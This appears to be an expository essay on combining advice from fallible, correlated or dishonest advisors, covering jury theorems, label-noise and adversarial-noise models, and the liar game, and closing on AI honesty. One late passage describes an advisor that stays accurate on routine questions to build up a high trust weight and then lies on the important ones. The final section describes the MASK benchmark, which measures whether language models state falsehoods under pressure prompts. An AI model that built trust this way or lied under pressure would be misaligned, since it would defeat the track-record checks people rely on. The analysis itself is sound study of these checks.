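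Suppose nine advisors rely on the same evidence. On three quarters of the questions the evidence is sound, and each advisor is right 70% of the time. On the other quarter it is misleading, and each is right 30% of the time. Their errors are independent given the state of the evidence. Each advisor is right on 60% of questions overall, as before, but the majority of nine is right on 70% instead of 73%. The difference grows with the size of the group. The majority would almost always be right if there were enough independent advisors, but with shared evidence its accuracy cannot exceed 75%, the share of questions on which the evidence is sound.

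Shared evidence can also make a large group less accurate than one of its members. Suppose the evidence is mildly misleading on 60% of questions, where each advisor is right 45% of the time, and very clear on the rest, where each is right 90% of the time. Each advisor is then right on 63% of questions overall. A majority vote of nine advisors is no more accurate than one advisor, a vote of 99 is right about half the time, and accuracy approaches 40% as the group grows. The competence premise holds because each advisor is right more than half the time overall, but without independence it does not guarantee an accurate majority.

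Others describe shared error as a correlation. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) proves, for one standard model of correlated votes, that the accuracy of a majority of three falls steadily from 3p² − 2p³ to p as the correlation rises from 0 to 1. At p = 0.6, that is a fall from 64.8% to 60%. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, treat each advisor's judgement as the sum of a shared part and a private part. Adding advisors averages out the private parts and leaves the shared part untouched, so the majority's error rate approaches

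Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between the advisors' underlying judgements. If each advisor is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.5, the error rate falls from 20% to about 12%, however many advisors vote. AI models have correlations large enough for this to matter: for most pairs of models from different families that Li and Hai measured, the formula leaves 21% to 90% of a single model's error in place.

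Unanimous advice is also weaker evidence when advisors share errors. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a unanimous panel looks the same whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong. If K advisors are independent and each is right with probability p, a unanimous answer is correct with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^K). With nine advisors who are each right 60% of the time, that probability is 97.5% if they err independently and 60% if they always err together.

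A decision-maker can look for signs that advisors are not independent without knowing the correct answers. Nine independent advisors who are each right 60% of the time would be unanimous on only about 1% of questions. Sasahara and colleagues call a shortage of disagreement a "dissent deficit", and treat it as evidence of dependence if easy questions and unequal accuracy don't explain it. Disagreement is normal even among accurate advisors. If 20 independent advisors are each right 90% of the time, at least two dissent on about 61% of questions, yet the majority is almost never wrong.

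### Objections to the theorem, and replies

Some theorems imply that a large enough electorate is infallible. Hardly anyone believes this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that these theorems might be read as arguments against their own premises.

One reply is to keep the theorem but require independence only given the facts that influence everyone, such as the evidence. The votes of jurors who heard the same witness are correlated, but they may be independent given the testimony. The competence premise must then hold given those facts too, so jurors would have to be right more than half the time even when a witness lies convincingly, which is implausible. Holding more facts fixed makes independence more plausible but competence less plausible, so the two premises are rarely justified together.

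Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) offer a weaker theorem that avoids this dilemma. They keep independence given the facts but let competence vary with them, as long as it is above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below by that amount. Larger groups are still at least as good as smaller ones, but their accuracy approaches the probability that the facts point the right way (plus half the probability that they point neither way). The example with a 75% ceiling meets this condition because advisors' competence is 70% more often than it is 30%, but the example with a 40% limit does not. I find this version the most useful for advice because it replaces a guarantee of near-certainty with a limit that depends on how often the shared evidence is misleading, which a decision-maker can ask about.

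A group might escape the ceiling if each member collects separate evidence. Doctors who each run their own test on the same patient come closer to Condorcet's premises than doctors who all read one scan, although a faulty batch of test kits would still give them a shared source of error.

Another objection to jury theorems is that some questions have no correct answer. The theorems need a standard of correctness that is independent of the vote, though it need not be a deep moral truth. The question must also be clear. If half the raters choose the more truthful response and half choose the more pleasant one, they are answering different questions rather than making random errors about the same one, and adding raters will not settle which question the developer meant to ask.

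### Learning from labels that are sometimes wrong

A learning algorithm often gets only one answer per question and has to find a general rule from many labelled examples, such as emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. The simplest model of errors in those labels is random classification noise, which Angluin and Laird introduced in 1988. Each label is flipped independently with the same probability η, which is below one half. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains why an algorithm can still find the right rule.

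Let R be the share of questions on which a candidate rule is wrong. The rule disagrees with a noisy label in two cases:

1. The label is correct and the rule is wrong, which has probability (1 − η)R.
2. The label is wrong and the rule is right, which has probability η(1 − R).

If noise randomly flips a fraction η of the labels, a rule with true error R disagrees with a fraction η + (1 − 2η)R of them. When η is below 50%, 1 − 2η is positive, so a rule with a higher true error also disagrees with more of the labels. The noise therefore leaves the ranking of rules unchanged but shrinks the gaps between them. If two rules are wrong on 5% and 10% of questions, they disagree with 23% and 26% of labels when η is 20%, and with 45.5% and 46% when η is 45%.

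Smaller gaps take more data to detect. In the bound that Diochnos gives, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2 ln(2H/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

examples, where H is the number of candidate rules (one of which is correct), ε is the error the learner will accept and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With 1,000 rules and both ε and δ at 5%, the bound is about 23,500 examples when η is 20%, about 212,000 when it is 40% and over 21 million when it is 49%. At exactly one half, the labels contain no information. Below that, the learner can reach any accuracy with enough examples, though for some kinds of rule nobody knows a fast way to search through the candidates. This is a real advantage over malicious and nasty noise, in which an adversary corrupts the examples and, as Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, note, the noise rate puts a floor under the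 achievable error.

Random errors can be more common for one true answer than for the other. In the first round of Carragher and Hancock's experiment, people were wrong on 15% of matching pairs and 21% of mismatched ones. Diochnos calls this kind of model class-conditional noise. The two error rates are usually required to add up to less than 1, so one of them can exceed one half. Repetition can still correct for such errors if the decision-maker combines the answers in the right way. Suppose a safety reviewer has a 60% chance of missing each dangerous action and never flags a safe one. If nine such reviewers vote independently, the majority lets a dangerous action through 73% of the time. If a single flag is enough to stop an action, they catch 99% of the dangerous ones.

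### When some questions are harder than others

Assuming one error rate for every question is rarely realistic. Most people can tell an obvious scam from a message from their mother, but a marketing email from a shop they once used is harder to classify. Massart noise allows the chance of a flipped label, η(x), to differ for each question x, as long as it never exceeds a bound η_b that is below one half. Diochnos gives the example of cases near the boundary between two categories, which look alike but have different correct labels. Errors on different examples remain independent.

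Under the definitions here, Massart noise combines both kinds of error. The error rate depends on the question, which is systematic, but whether a particular label is wrong is random. Repetition works because the correct answer is the more likely one on every question, but it removes fewer errors when they are unevenly spread. In the second row of the table of nine answers, where the bound is 40%, nine answers leave 13.3% wrong, compared with 2% when the same number of errors is spread evenly.

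Label noise that varies across questions can distort the ranking of imperfect rules. Suppose one rule is wrong on 10% of questions, all easy and free of noise, and another is wrong on 15%, all hard and with labels flipped 45% of the time. Each mistake on a question x adds 1 − 2η(x) to a rule's expected disagreement with the labels, where η(x) is the flip rate. The first rule's mistakes therefore add 10 percentage points and the second rule's only 1.5, so the second rule looks more accurate even though it is wrong more often. A perfect rule would still rank first because it makes no mistakes.

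Finding a good rule can also take more computation when noise is uneven than when it is even. One common type of rule adds up weighted features and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) reports that fast algorithms exist for data from a bell-shaped distribution when the threshold is zero. With an arbitrary threshold, the running time grows faster than any fixed power of the number of features as the required accuracy increases.

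Massart noise still excludes trick questions, which most people get wrong, because η(x) would be above one half. It also excludes correlated mistakes, as when a rater misreads the instructions and mislabels a whole batch, and questions on which people do no better than guess. Tsybakov noise, a looser model, lets the error rate come arbitrarily close to one half on some questions, provided those questions are rare enough.

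### Three hard cases

Suppose a rater always prefers the longer of two responses, and the longer response is better in 80% of pairs. The rater's error is systematic, because it always falls on the same 20% of pairs. It violates the Massart condition because the error rate on those pairs is 100%. More data from this rater hurts a learning algorithm, because the rule "longer is better" fits every label while the true rule fits only 80% of them.

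JCGM notes that people can correct for a systematic error once they know about it. If a rater only leaned towards length, the developer could estimate the lean and subtract it. That doesn't work here because the clicks show only which response is longer, which the developer could have learned by counting words.

A rater might always click on the left-hand response while the software shuffles the positions each time. The better response is on the left half the time, whatever the pair, so this rater makes random errors at a rate of exactly one half. Asking again doesn't help, though for a different reason than with the longer-answer rater. Each answer is as random as a coin toss, so averaging them gives no information about which response is better. The competence premise fails, and so does the requirement that η be below one half.

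The result is better for a rater who clicks left without looking 40% of the time, at random, and judges correctly otherwise. Shuffling makes half of those careless clicks right, which leaves a random error rate of 20%, and nine showings of the same pair reduce it to 2%. This requires a fresh shuffle for every showing, so whether an error is random can depend on how the decision-maker asks. If the software shuffles once and keeps the layout, the careless clicks all go to the same response. Each click is then wrong 40% of the time if the better response is on the right, and never wrong if it is on the left. This matches the second row of the table, with 13.3% wrong after nine answers.

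The last case is two raters who have no contact with each other but trained from the same guidebook. The guidebook is wrong on 10% of questions, and both raters follow it into error on all of them. On the other 90%, each rater makes an independent error one time in nine. Each is therefore wrong on 20% of questions overall. If all their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of questions, but because they share the guidebook's errors, both are wrong on about 11%.

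The raters' slips are random, but the errors they learned from the guidebook are systematic, so adding raters corrects only the slips. A majority of nine raters with this training is wrong on just over 10% of questions, and the guidebook is wrong on nearly all of those. To find these errors, the decision-maker needs a rater who learned from a different book, or a check on the guidebook itself. High agreement among the nine shows that they learned the guidebook well. It is good evidence that they are right only when the guidebook is right or sets the standard, as when a developer wants responses that follow its house style.

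## Adversarial corruption and what the corrupter is allowed to do

The raters all make errors in the same places because they follow the same guidebook, but nobody chose those places to do harm. A guarantee against adversarial corruption has to hold for every placement of errors within the stated limit, including the most harmful one.

Suppose a decision-maker asks 20 yes-or-no questions five times each and follows the majority on each question, and 10 of the 100 answers are wrong. If every placement of the 10 errors is equally likely, the decision-maker gets all 20 questions right about 87% of the time. But three errors on the same question overturn its majority, so an adversary who chooses where the errors go can spoil three questions. Against an adversary, the decision-maker is guaranteed only that at least 17 of the 20 final answers are right.

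### The corrupter's powers

Adversarial models differ in what they let the corrupter do:

- How many answers can the corrupter change? The limit may be a fixed number or a share of all answers.
- Does the corrupter see all the questions before answering any of them?
- Can the corrupter save up lies for later, or does the limit apply at every moment?
- If there are several corrupt advisors, do they coordinate?
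- Does the corrupter know the truth? Someone who doesn't know which drug is harmful can't reliably recommend it.

Corrupt advisors who coordinate can all push the forecast in the same direction. Suppose seven sound advisors put the chance of rain at 20, 25, 30, 30, 35, 35 and 40%, which averages 31%, and two corrupt ones both say 100%. The average of all nine rises to 46%. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024) studies how best to combine such forecasts when up to k experts may report anything. If the share of adversaries is small enough, the rule with the smallest worst-case loss is to drop the k highest and k lowest reports and average the rest, which gives 34% here. That loss depends on the share of adversaries, so adding advisors doesn't help if the same share of them is corrupt.

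### Twenty questions with a liar

A guessing game shows how much the other powers matter. Carole thinks of a number from one to a million, and Paul has to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. If she always tells the truth, 20 questions are enough, because each question can halve the possibilities and 2^20 is just over a million.

If Carole may lie up to k times, Paul could ask every question 2k + 1 times and follow the majority. For a million numbers and one lie, that takes 60 questions. *The entropy of lies* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2018) cites a result that the best strategy for n numbers needs only roughly log n + k log log n questions (all logarithms here are to base 2), or about 24 in the same case.

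In a long series of questions, it is more natural to limit the share of lies. Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, let Carole lie on a fraction r of the questions, and found that the fraction Paul can tolerate depends on the exact rules:

| Rule | Paul can always find the number if r is below |
| --- | --- |
| At every moment, at most a fraction r of Carole's answers so far are lies | 1/2 |
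| At most a fraction r of all her answers are lies | 1/3 |
| The same total limit, but Carole sees all the questions before answering | 1/4 |

Below each threshold, Paul needs a number of questions proportional to log n. Above it, he cannot succeed however many questions he asks, unless there are very few numbers to choose from.

### From one half to one third: saving lies for later

Suppose r is 40% and the limit applies at every moment. Carole's first two answers must then be true, because even one lie in two answers would be 50%. Later she can sometimes lie, but Paul can settle any question by repeating it. One of the two answers must come up at least half the time, so its count eventually exceeds 40% of all the answers so far. That many answers can't all be lies, so the answer is true. After 100 earlier questions, just over 400 repetitions are always enough. This strategy is inefficient,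 but it shows why the threshold is one half.

If the limit applies only to the total, Carole can lie whenever she likes until she reaches it. In a game of 1,000 questions with a limit of 400 lies, her first 400 answers may all be lies. To settle one question by repetition, Paul would have to ask it 801 times, which leaves too few questions to settle another.

Cleverer questions help Paul only until Carole can lie in one third of her answers. Gupta and Zhang (2024) prove this in *List Decoding Bounds for Binary Codes with Noiseless Feedback*, using three coins on a number line. In terms of the game, Carole picks three numbers, A, B and C, and counts how many lies she would have told if each were the right one. She wins if two of the counts are within the limit at the end, because Paul can't tell which of those two numbers is right.

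Take a game with 30 questions and 10 lies:

1. Any yes-or-no question puts at least two of the three numbers on the same side, so one of the possible answers contradicts at most one of them. Carole gives that answer.
2. The three tallies together therefore rise by at most 1 per question. If they rose evenly, each would end at 10 or less.
3. Paul can make them rise unevenly. After 20 questions, they might be 0 for A, 10 for B and 10 for C.
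4. From then on, Carole always gives the answer that agrees with B. B stays at 10. Even if every remaining answer contradicts A, its tally only reaches 10.

A and B are both still possible after the last question. Carole doesn't need to have chosen between them, since Paul's strategy has to work whichever number she had in mind. She couldn't do this with only two numbers left, because Paul could ask questions that separate them, and every answer would add 1 to one of the two tallies.

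### A strategy that works below one third

Dhagat, Gács and Winkler (1991), in *On Playing “Twenty Questions” with a Liar*, describe a strategy that tolerates any total share of lies below one third. Paul narrows the range by halves and checks each step against earlier ones. Suppose the number is 11, out of 1 to 16:

1. Paul asks whether it is between 1 and 8. Carole truthfully says no.
2. He asks whether it is between 9 and 16. She truthfully says yes, so he provisionally trusts that range.
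3. He asks whether it is between 9 and 12. She lies and says no.
4. He asks whether it is between 13 and 16. She truthfully says no.

The last three answers contradict one another, so at least one is a lie. Paul doesn't know which, so he discards all three and goes back to the full range. If the answer for either half had been yes, he would have trusted it and continued from there. Once he is down to a single number, he keeps asking about it. Each further yes supports it, and each no cancels one earlier yes.

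A lie can thus cancel at most three answers. In a game of Q questions, Carole can cancel at most 3rQ of them, which leaves at least (1 − 3r)Q. Each halving uses up at most two of those, so Paul is sure to find the number if

Q ≥ (2 log n + 1) / (1 − 3r).

As r approaches one third, Carole can cancel nearly everything, and the number of questions grows without limit.

Paul also has to remember the first answer, the no about 1 to 8, so that he can go back to the second question directly. Dhagat and colleagues leave this out of their description, but their count depends on it. If Paul asked the first question again each time, Carole could repeat the same four steps forever while lying only a quarter of the time.

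The strategy works because later questions test earlier answers. If Paul can only ask about separate facts, such as the binary digits of the number, Carole can concentrate her lies on a single digit. An exact bound from Dhagat and colleagues implies that at a lie rate of 10%, Paul can't identify the number among more than 512 possibilities, however many questions he asks. Someone who asks an advisor many unrelated questions has the same problem, because the advisor can use all its lies on the one that matters.

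### From one third to one quarter: fixed questions

Suppose Paul has to submit all his questions at the start. Each number then has a fixed list of true answers. If the lists for two numbers differ on D questions, Carole can lie on half of them, and her answers will fit both numbers equally well.

She can always find a suitable pair. A yes-or-no question separates at most about half of all pairs, which happens when half the numbers are on each side. The lists for an average pair therefore differ on at most about half the questions, so at least one pair differs on no more than that. She lies on half of the questions where that pair differs, which is at most about a quarter of all the answers. In an adaptive game, Paul would notice that two numbers were left and ask questions that separate them.

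At exactly one quarter, Paul can still win, but the number of questions he needs is proportional to n instead of log n.

The threshold is lower because Paul loses the ability to adapt his questions, although the table describes it as something Carole gains. A guarantee of certainty has to cover every placement of lies, including those a liar could reach by luck without reading the list of questions. Engineers study the same game as a problem of sending messages over an unreliable line, and they call Paul's ability to adapt feedback. *Binary Error-Correcting Codes with Minimal Noiseless Feedback* (2022) shows that a little feedback is enough to get arbitrarily close to one third. The number of rounds is fixed, and the total length of the feedback grows only with the logarithm of the message's length.

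### Random lies

Now suppose that Carole lies at random, with probability p on each question. Dagan and colleagues credit the mathematician Alfréd Rényi with the number of questions Paul needs for a constant chance of success, which is about

log n / (1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

H(p) is the binary entropy of the lie rate, a measure of how unpredictable the lies are. Paul needs log n bits to identify the number, and each answer gives him at most 1 − H(p) bits. At a lie rate of 40%, that is 0.029 bits per answer. For a million numbers he needs 19.9 bits, so he must ask at least roughly 690 questions.

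*Noisy searching* (Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, 2021) analyses a method that comes close to this count. Paul weights every number by how likely it is, asks a question that splits the total weight as evenly as possible, and updates the weights after each answer. At a lie rate of 40%, he multiplies the weights of numbers that agree with the answer by 0.6 and the others by 0.4.

For questions of the form "is it less than y?", a formula in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) implies that at a 40% lie rate, Paul needs on average about 57 more questions for each tenfold reduction in his chance of error. He would need about 1,030 questions in total to reduce that chance to one in a million.

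For a million numbers, random lies and lies limited only in total compare as follows:

| Share of lies | Random lies, Rényi's count | Lies limited in total, Dhagat and colleagues' strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 38 | 59 |
| 20% | 72 | 103 |
| 30% | 168 | 410 |
| 33% | 234 | 4,100 |
| 40% | 686 | No number is enough |

The guarantees in the two columns differ. Paul is only probably right against random lies, since they might happen to fall in the worst places, but he is certain to be right against limited lies as long as Carole keeps to the limit. At 40%, he can have high confidence against random lies but can't have certainty against limited ones.

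That impossibility depends on the details of the game. Gupta and Zhang prove that if Paul may name two numbers, one of which must be right, he can tolerate any total share of lies below 3/7, or about 43%. So at 40% he can still narrow a million possibilities down to two.

Richer answers help even more, such as when Paul names a number and Carole replies "higher", "lower" or "that's it". If he names the middle of three candidates, every reply contradicts two of them, so she can no longer protect two at once. Dereniowski, Tiegel and colleagues (2018) prove in *A Framework for Searching in Graphs in the Presence of Errors* that with such replies Paul can tolerate any total share of lies below one half. Their bound on the number of questions matches Rényi's formula. At 40% lies, Paul can therefore be certain of the number after about 690 questions, even though Carole chooses where to lie.

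### What the corrupter knows

The corrupter's knowledge matters when a guarantee only has to hold with high probability. *Sufficiently Myopic Adversaries are Blind* (2016) considers a jammer who can flip up to a fraction p of the bits in a message. If the jammer sees the whole message and p is above 25%, the sender can't communicate at any useful rate. A jammer who sees nothing does no more harm than random flips, so at p = 30%, 1,000 transmitted bits can still carry up to about 119 bits of information. If the jammer sees a copy of the message with some bits wrong, and the share of wrong bits is larger than p, the jammer does no more harm than one who sees nothing.

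Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, compare a corrupter who looks at the data before changing it with one who must commit to a policy in advance. They show that any algorithm that copes with the committed corrupter can be modified to cope with the one who sees the data, by collecting a much larger sample and running on a random part of it. The corrupter sees the large sample but doesn't know which examples the algorithm will use.

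In the proof, the sample grows to roughly the fourth power of its original size, with further factors that depend on the accuracy required and the number of changes the corrupter can make. Some growth is unavoidable. For example, estimating how many of a million possible values a source produces, while a corrupter deletes some of the data, takes on the order of a thousand examples if the corrupter must commit to its strategy before seeing the data, and on the order of a million if it sees the data first. The equivalence between these two kinds of corrupter can also fail when there are infinitely many possible examples.

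### Malicious and nasty noise

The theory of learning from labelled examples has two standard adversarial models.

- Malicious noise: each example independently has a probability η of falling into the adversary's hands. The adversary can replace it with anything, changing the question as well as the label.
- Nasty noise: the adversary sees the whole clean data set and then chooses which examples to replace, up to a fraction of about η.

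Suppose 20 of 1,000 emails are examples of a rare scam, and the adversary controls 2% of the data, about 20 emails. A malicious adversary gets a random 20, which usually include at most one of the scams. It can turn all 20 into copies of the scam marked "safe", so the learner sees about as many marked "safe" as "scam". A nasty adversary can choose the 20 real scams and mark them "safe", so the learner sees no evidence that they are scams.

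Malicious noise limits accuracy no matter how much data the learner has. Suppose two rules disagree only on one kind of question, which makes up 10% of all questions, and an adversary controls 91 of 1,000 examples. About 91 of the 909 clean examples concern the disputed question, and the adversary makes all 91 of its examples copies of that question with the opposite label. The learner then sees about equal support for each rule, whichever is right. If it has to choose one, it may be wrong on 10% of all questions.

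In general, the adversary can force a tie on a share e of all questions when η ≥ (1 − η)e, or equivalently when η ≥ e/(1 + e). *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Shen, 2021) gives e/(1 + e) as the highest malicious noise rate that a learner aiming for error e can tolerate. For e = 10%, this is about 9%. If the labels were flipped at random instead, the learner could tolerate any rate below 50%.

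A nasty adversary who can corrupt a share η of the data can flip half the labels on a question that makes up 2η of the data, which produces a tie. A learner aiming for 10% error can therefore tolerate at most 5% nasty noise.

Both limits assume that the learner gives one fixed answer to each question. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, works out what a learner can achieve if it may also answer at random. In the example of the tie, tossing a coin on the disputed question gives an error of 5% whichever rule is right, instead of a possible 10%. Researchers had known since 1999 that no learner could do better than halving the error in this way, but they could achieve it only with more data than there are possible questions. Blanc achieves it with a reasonable amount of data and also settles the best error under nasty noise, which is 1.5η, or η if the learner knows how common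 each kind of question is. For a learner aiming at 10% error, these results imply the following limits on the noise rate:

| What the adversary does | Fixed answers | Random answers allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious noise | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| Nasty noise | 5% | 6.7%, or 10% if the learner knows how common each kind of question is |
| Nasty noise, but changing only labels | 5% | 10% |

A learner with fixed answers can do about as well as one that answers at random if no question comes up often. Blanc also proves that no single algorithm achieves the best error both under malicious noise and when a nasty adversary changes only labels, so the designer has to decide which to prepare for.

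If computing time is no concern, a learner can search for the rule that fits the data best, and its error is proportional to η under either malicious or nasty noise. Blanc and colleagues show in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that the two models are nearly equivalent for fast algorithms that have to work for any mix of questions. For example, a fast learner with 10% error under 5% malicious noise can be turned into one with about 14.5% error under 5% nasty noise.

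When the algorithm only has to work for one known mix of questions, however, the gap between the two kinds of noise can be arbitrarily large. For example, there are learning problems on which fast algorithms can tolerate 100 times as much malicious noise as nasty noise. The proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The gap shrinks to a factor of two for algorithms that ignore contradictions, meaning that adding the same question twice with opposite labels doesn't change their output.

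Fast algorithms can tolerate far less noise than the limits in the table. For rules that add up weighted features, Shen cites a general method that tolerates malicious noise at a rate proportional to e/d, where d is the number of features. With 100 features and a target error of 10%, that is on the order of 0.1%. Researchers have reached rates proportional to e, but only by assuming the clean data follows a well-behaved distribution, such as a bell curve.

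*Popular decision tree algorithms are provably noise tolerant* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) studies the programs commonly used to learn decision trees, which sort cases by a series of simple tests. These programs tolerate a rate of nasty noise proportional to the target error multiplied by how much better than guessing each test is. If each test beats guessing by 10 percentage points and the target error is 10%, the tolerable rate is on the order of 1%. An adversary who controls much more of the data than that can force the program to grow an enormous tree before it reaches the target.

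## Competence above chance and honesty are separate properties

An adversary who puts errors where they do the most harm usually has to know the right answers. Such an advisor is competent and dishonest at once. This is possible because competence depends on what an advisor believes, and honesty on whether the advisor reports it. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, write B for a belief and S for a statement. If T is the truth, the two properties are:

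- Competence above chance: B = T more often than guessing would achieve. On yes-or-no questions with balanced answers, that means more than half the time.
- Honesty: S = B, whether or not B is true.

Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker wants the listener to accept. A sincere mistake is therefore not a lie, and someone who lies about a false belief may accidentally say something true.

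Suppose a driver asks a mechanic whether her car needs a new gearbox:

| | Competent | Incompetent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | Diagnoses the gearbox correctly and tells her | Mistakes a loose exhaust for a failing gearbox and sincerely advises a new one |
| Dishonest | Sees that the gearbox is fine and sells her a new one | Thinks a failing gearbox is fine, tries to cheat her by selling her a new one, and so gives the right advice |

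In the last case, the two faults cancel out. Suppose an advisor's belief is right with probability c. The advisor reports it with probability h and otherwise says the opposite, and these lies are unrelated to whether the belief is right. The answer is then right with probability

hc + (1 − h)(1 − c) = ½ + 2(h − ½)(c − ½).

This exceeds one half when h and c are both above one half or both below it. An advisor whose beliefs are right 40% of the time and who always says the opposite of what it believes gives right answers 60% of the time. From the answers alone, a listener can't tell this advisor from an honest one whose beliefs are right 60% of the time.

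### What the theorems assume

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that advisors are independent and competent, meaning right more than half the time, but it doesn't require them to be honest. On a yes-or-no question, a liar whose beliefs are usually wrong can meet these conditions, while a sincere advisor who is right 40% of the time can't.

Results about honest majorities come from distributed computing, where an honest computer is one that follows its instructions. Some of these results guarantee only agreement, so loyal lieutenants can all obey the same order without knowing whether attacking is a good idea. Others, such as the 2f + 1 count, guarantee a right answer only if every sound advisor is right. That assumption is reasonable for a computer adding two numbers. But people and AI systems can give honest advice that is wrong, so saying that most of them are honest is a much weaker claim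 than saying that most are right.

### Nine advisors, five of them honest

Suppose five of nine advisors are honest, and each of those five is independently right 60% of the time. The decision-maker follows the majority. Because the honest five can err, the result depends on what the other four do.

| What the other four do | Majority is right |
| --- | --- |
| Stay silent | 68% |
| Flip coins | 64% |
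| Share a single opinion that is right 60% of the time | 62% |
| Form independent beliefs that are right 60% of the time, and state the opposite | 53% |
| Share one belief that is right 60% of the time, and all state the opposite | 44% |
| Know the truth and always deny it | 8% |

To check these figures, start with the number of honest advisors who are right. The chance that at least k of the five are right is:

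| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | 99.0% | 91.3% | 68.3% | 33.7% | 7.8% |

If the other four are silent, three right answers are a majority, which gives 68%. If all nine vote, the right answer needs five votes. When y of the other four vote for it, at least 5 − y of the honest advisors must be right. Four coin-flippers produce 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 right votes with probabilities of 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16, so the majority is right with probability

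(1 × 7.8% + 4 × 33.7% + 6 × 68.3% + 4 × 91.3% + 1 × 99.0%) / 16 ≈ 64%.

The calculation is the same for independent liars whose beliefs are 60% accurate, except that each of their votes is right 40% of the time. Advisors who vote as a block cast either four right votes or none. When they are liars who share one belief, the majority is right 0.4 × 99.0% + 0.6 × 7.8% ≈ 44% of the time. Four liars who know the truth never vote for it, so the majority is right only when all five honest advisors are, which happens 8% of the time.

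All nine advisors in the third row of the table are honest and right more than half the time, yet the decision-maker would do better if four of them stayed silent. Those four share one opinion, and a simple majority counts it four times, so it nearly always decides the outcome.

Changing how much the four liars know separates the effect of knowledge from that of coordination:

| How often the liars' beliefs are right | Majority is right if they lie independently | Majority is right if they share one belief and all deny it |
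| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 64% | 53% |
| 60% | 53% | 44% |
| 80% | 30% | 26% |
| 100% | 8% | 8% |

In both columns, liars do more harm the more they know. Coordination adds to the harm unless they know everything, in which case they all give the same wrong answer to a yes-or-no question without coordinating.

Making the honest advisors more accurate helps, but they have to be very accurate. Against four liars who know the truth, five honest advisors who are each right 90% of the time produce a correct majority 59% of the time. At 99% accuracy, they do so 95% of the time. Adding honest advisors also helps, but it takes many of them. An honest advisor who is right 60% of the time adds an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 votes to the correct answer's lead, while a liar who knows the truth subtracts one vote. Each liar therefore cancels five of these honest advisors, so about 20 are needed to give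 the majority an even chance of being correct against four liars.

### Why a known, constant liar is useful

These results assume that every vote counts equally. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, study a better rule, due to Nitzan and Paroush, for advisors who err independently. An advisor who is right with probability p gets the weight

w = log(p / (1 − p)),

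the logarithm of the odds of being right. The decision-maker adds up the weights on each side and picks the heavier side. With natural logarithms, an advisor who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, and one who is right 90% of the time has 2.20. This is why a decision-maker with one 90% advisor and two 60% advisors should ignore the weaker two, whose combined weight is only 0.81.

An advisor who is right 50% of the time gets zero weight, and a less accurate one gets negative weight. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) points out that a negative weight amounts to reversing the advisor's vote. If the decision-maker knows which four of nine independent advisors invert their 60% accurate beliefs, reversing those four votes makes each of the nine right 60% of the time and raises the majority's accuracy from 53% to 73%. Four advisors who always deny the truth are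 even more useful, because reversing any one of their votes gives the right answer every time.

Berend and Kontorovich prove that the weighted vote is wrong with probability at most exp(−Φ/2), where Φ is the sum of (p − ½)w over all advisors. When p is below one half, both factors are negative, so their product is positive. An advisor who is right 40% of the time therefore adds the same amount to Φ as one who is right 60% of the time, and only an advisor at 50% adds nothing.

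The rule assumes that the votes are independent. If the four liars share one belief, reversing each of their votes separately gives 62% accuracy, because that belief still counts four times. Counting it once gives 68%, no better than ignoring it. A known lie also reveals the truth only when there are two possible answers. With ten, it rules out just one.

### An advisor who is truthful until a question matters

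Decision-makers rarely know p, so they estimate it from past answers. In Berend and Kontorovich's simplest model, an advisor has independently answered m earlier questions, k of them correctly, and the estimate is k/m. Advisors' weights don't have to be exact. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* finds that weights with random errors can still correct almost any pattern of incompetence among voters.

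Some advisors answer routine questions accurately but lie on important ones, which makes their records misleading. Suppose a sixth advisor joins the five honest ones and gets 199 of 200 routine questions right. The newcomer's weight is log 199, or about 5.3, while the five honest advisors have a combined weight of 2.0, so the newcomer decides every question alone. If the newcomer then lies on an important question, the final answer is wrong even if all five honest advisors are right. If each advisor had one vote and a coin toss broke ties, the decision-maker would have a 51% chance of getting that question right.

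More data would not expose the mistake. An advisor who lies on one question in 200 is right 99.5% of the time, so the estimate is accurate. The mistake is to assume that an error is as likely on the next question as it was on the earlier ones. A negative weight would not help, because it would turn 199 right answers into wrong ones. The decision-maker would need a separate record for important questions, but these may be too rare to provide one. This problem is likely to arise when an advisor's interests differ from the listener's on only a few questions.

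### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

If an AI model gives a false answer, an ordinary accuracy test can't show whether the model lacked the knowledge or contradicted it. Ren and colleagues note that developers often present accuracy tests as honesty tests, so a model that has merely learned more facts looks more honest. Their benchmark, MASK, has about 1,500 examples and measures the two properties separately:

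1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for example in a press statement. The response supplies S.
2. Neutral questions about the same fact supply B. The test asks directly three times and, for yes-or-no facts, adds two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief on the matter.
3. A second language model identifies which position each response takes. A program then compares S with B to score honesty, and B with the truth to score accuracy.

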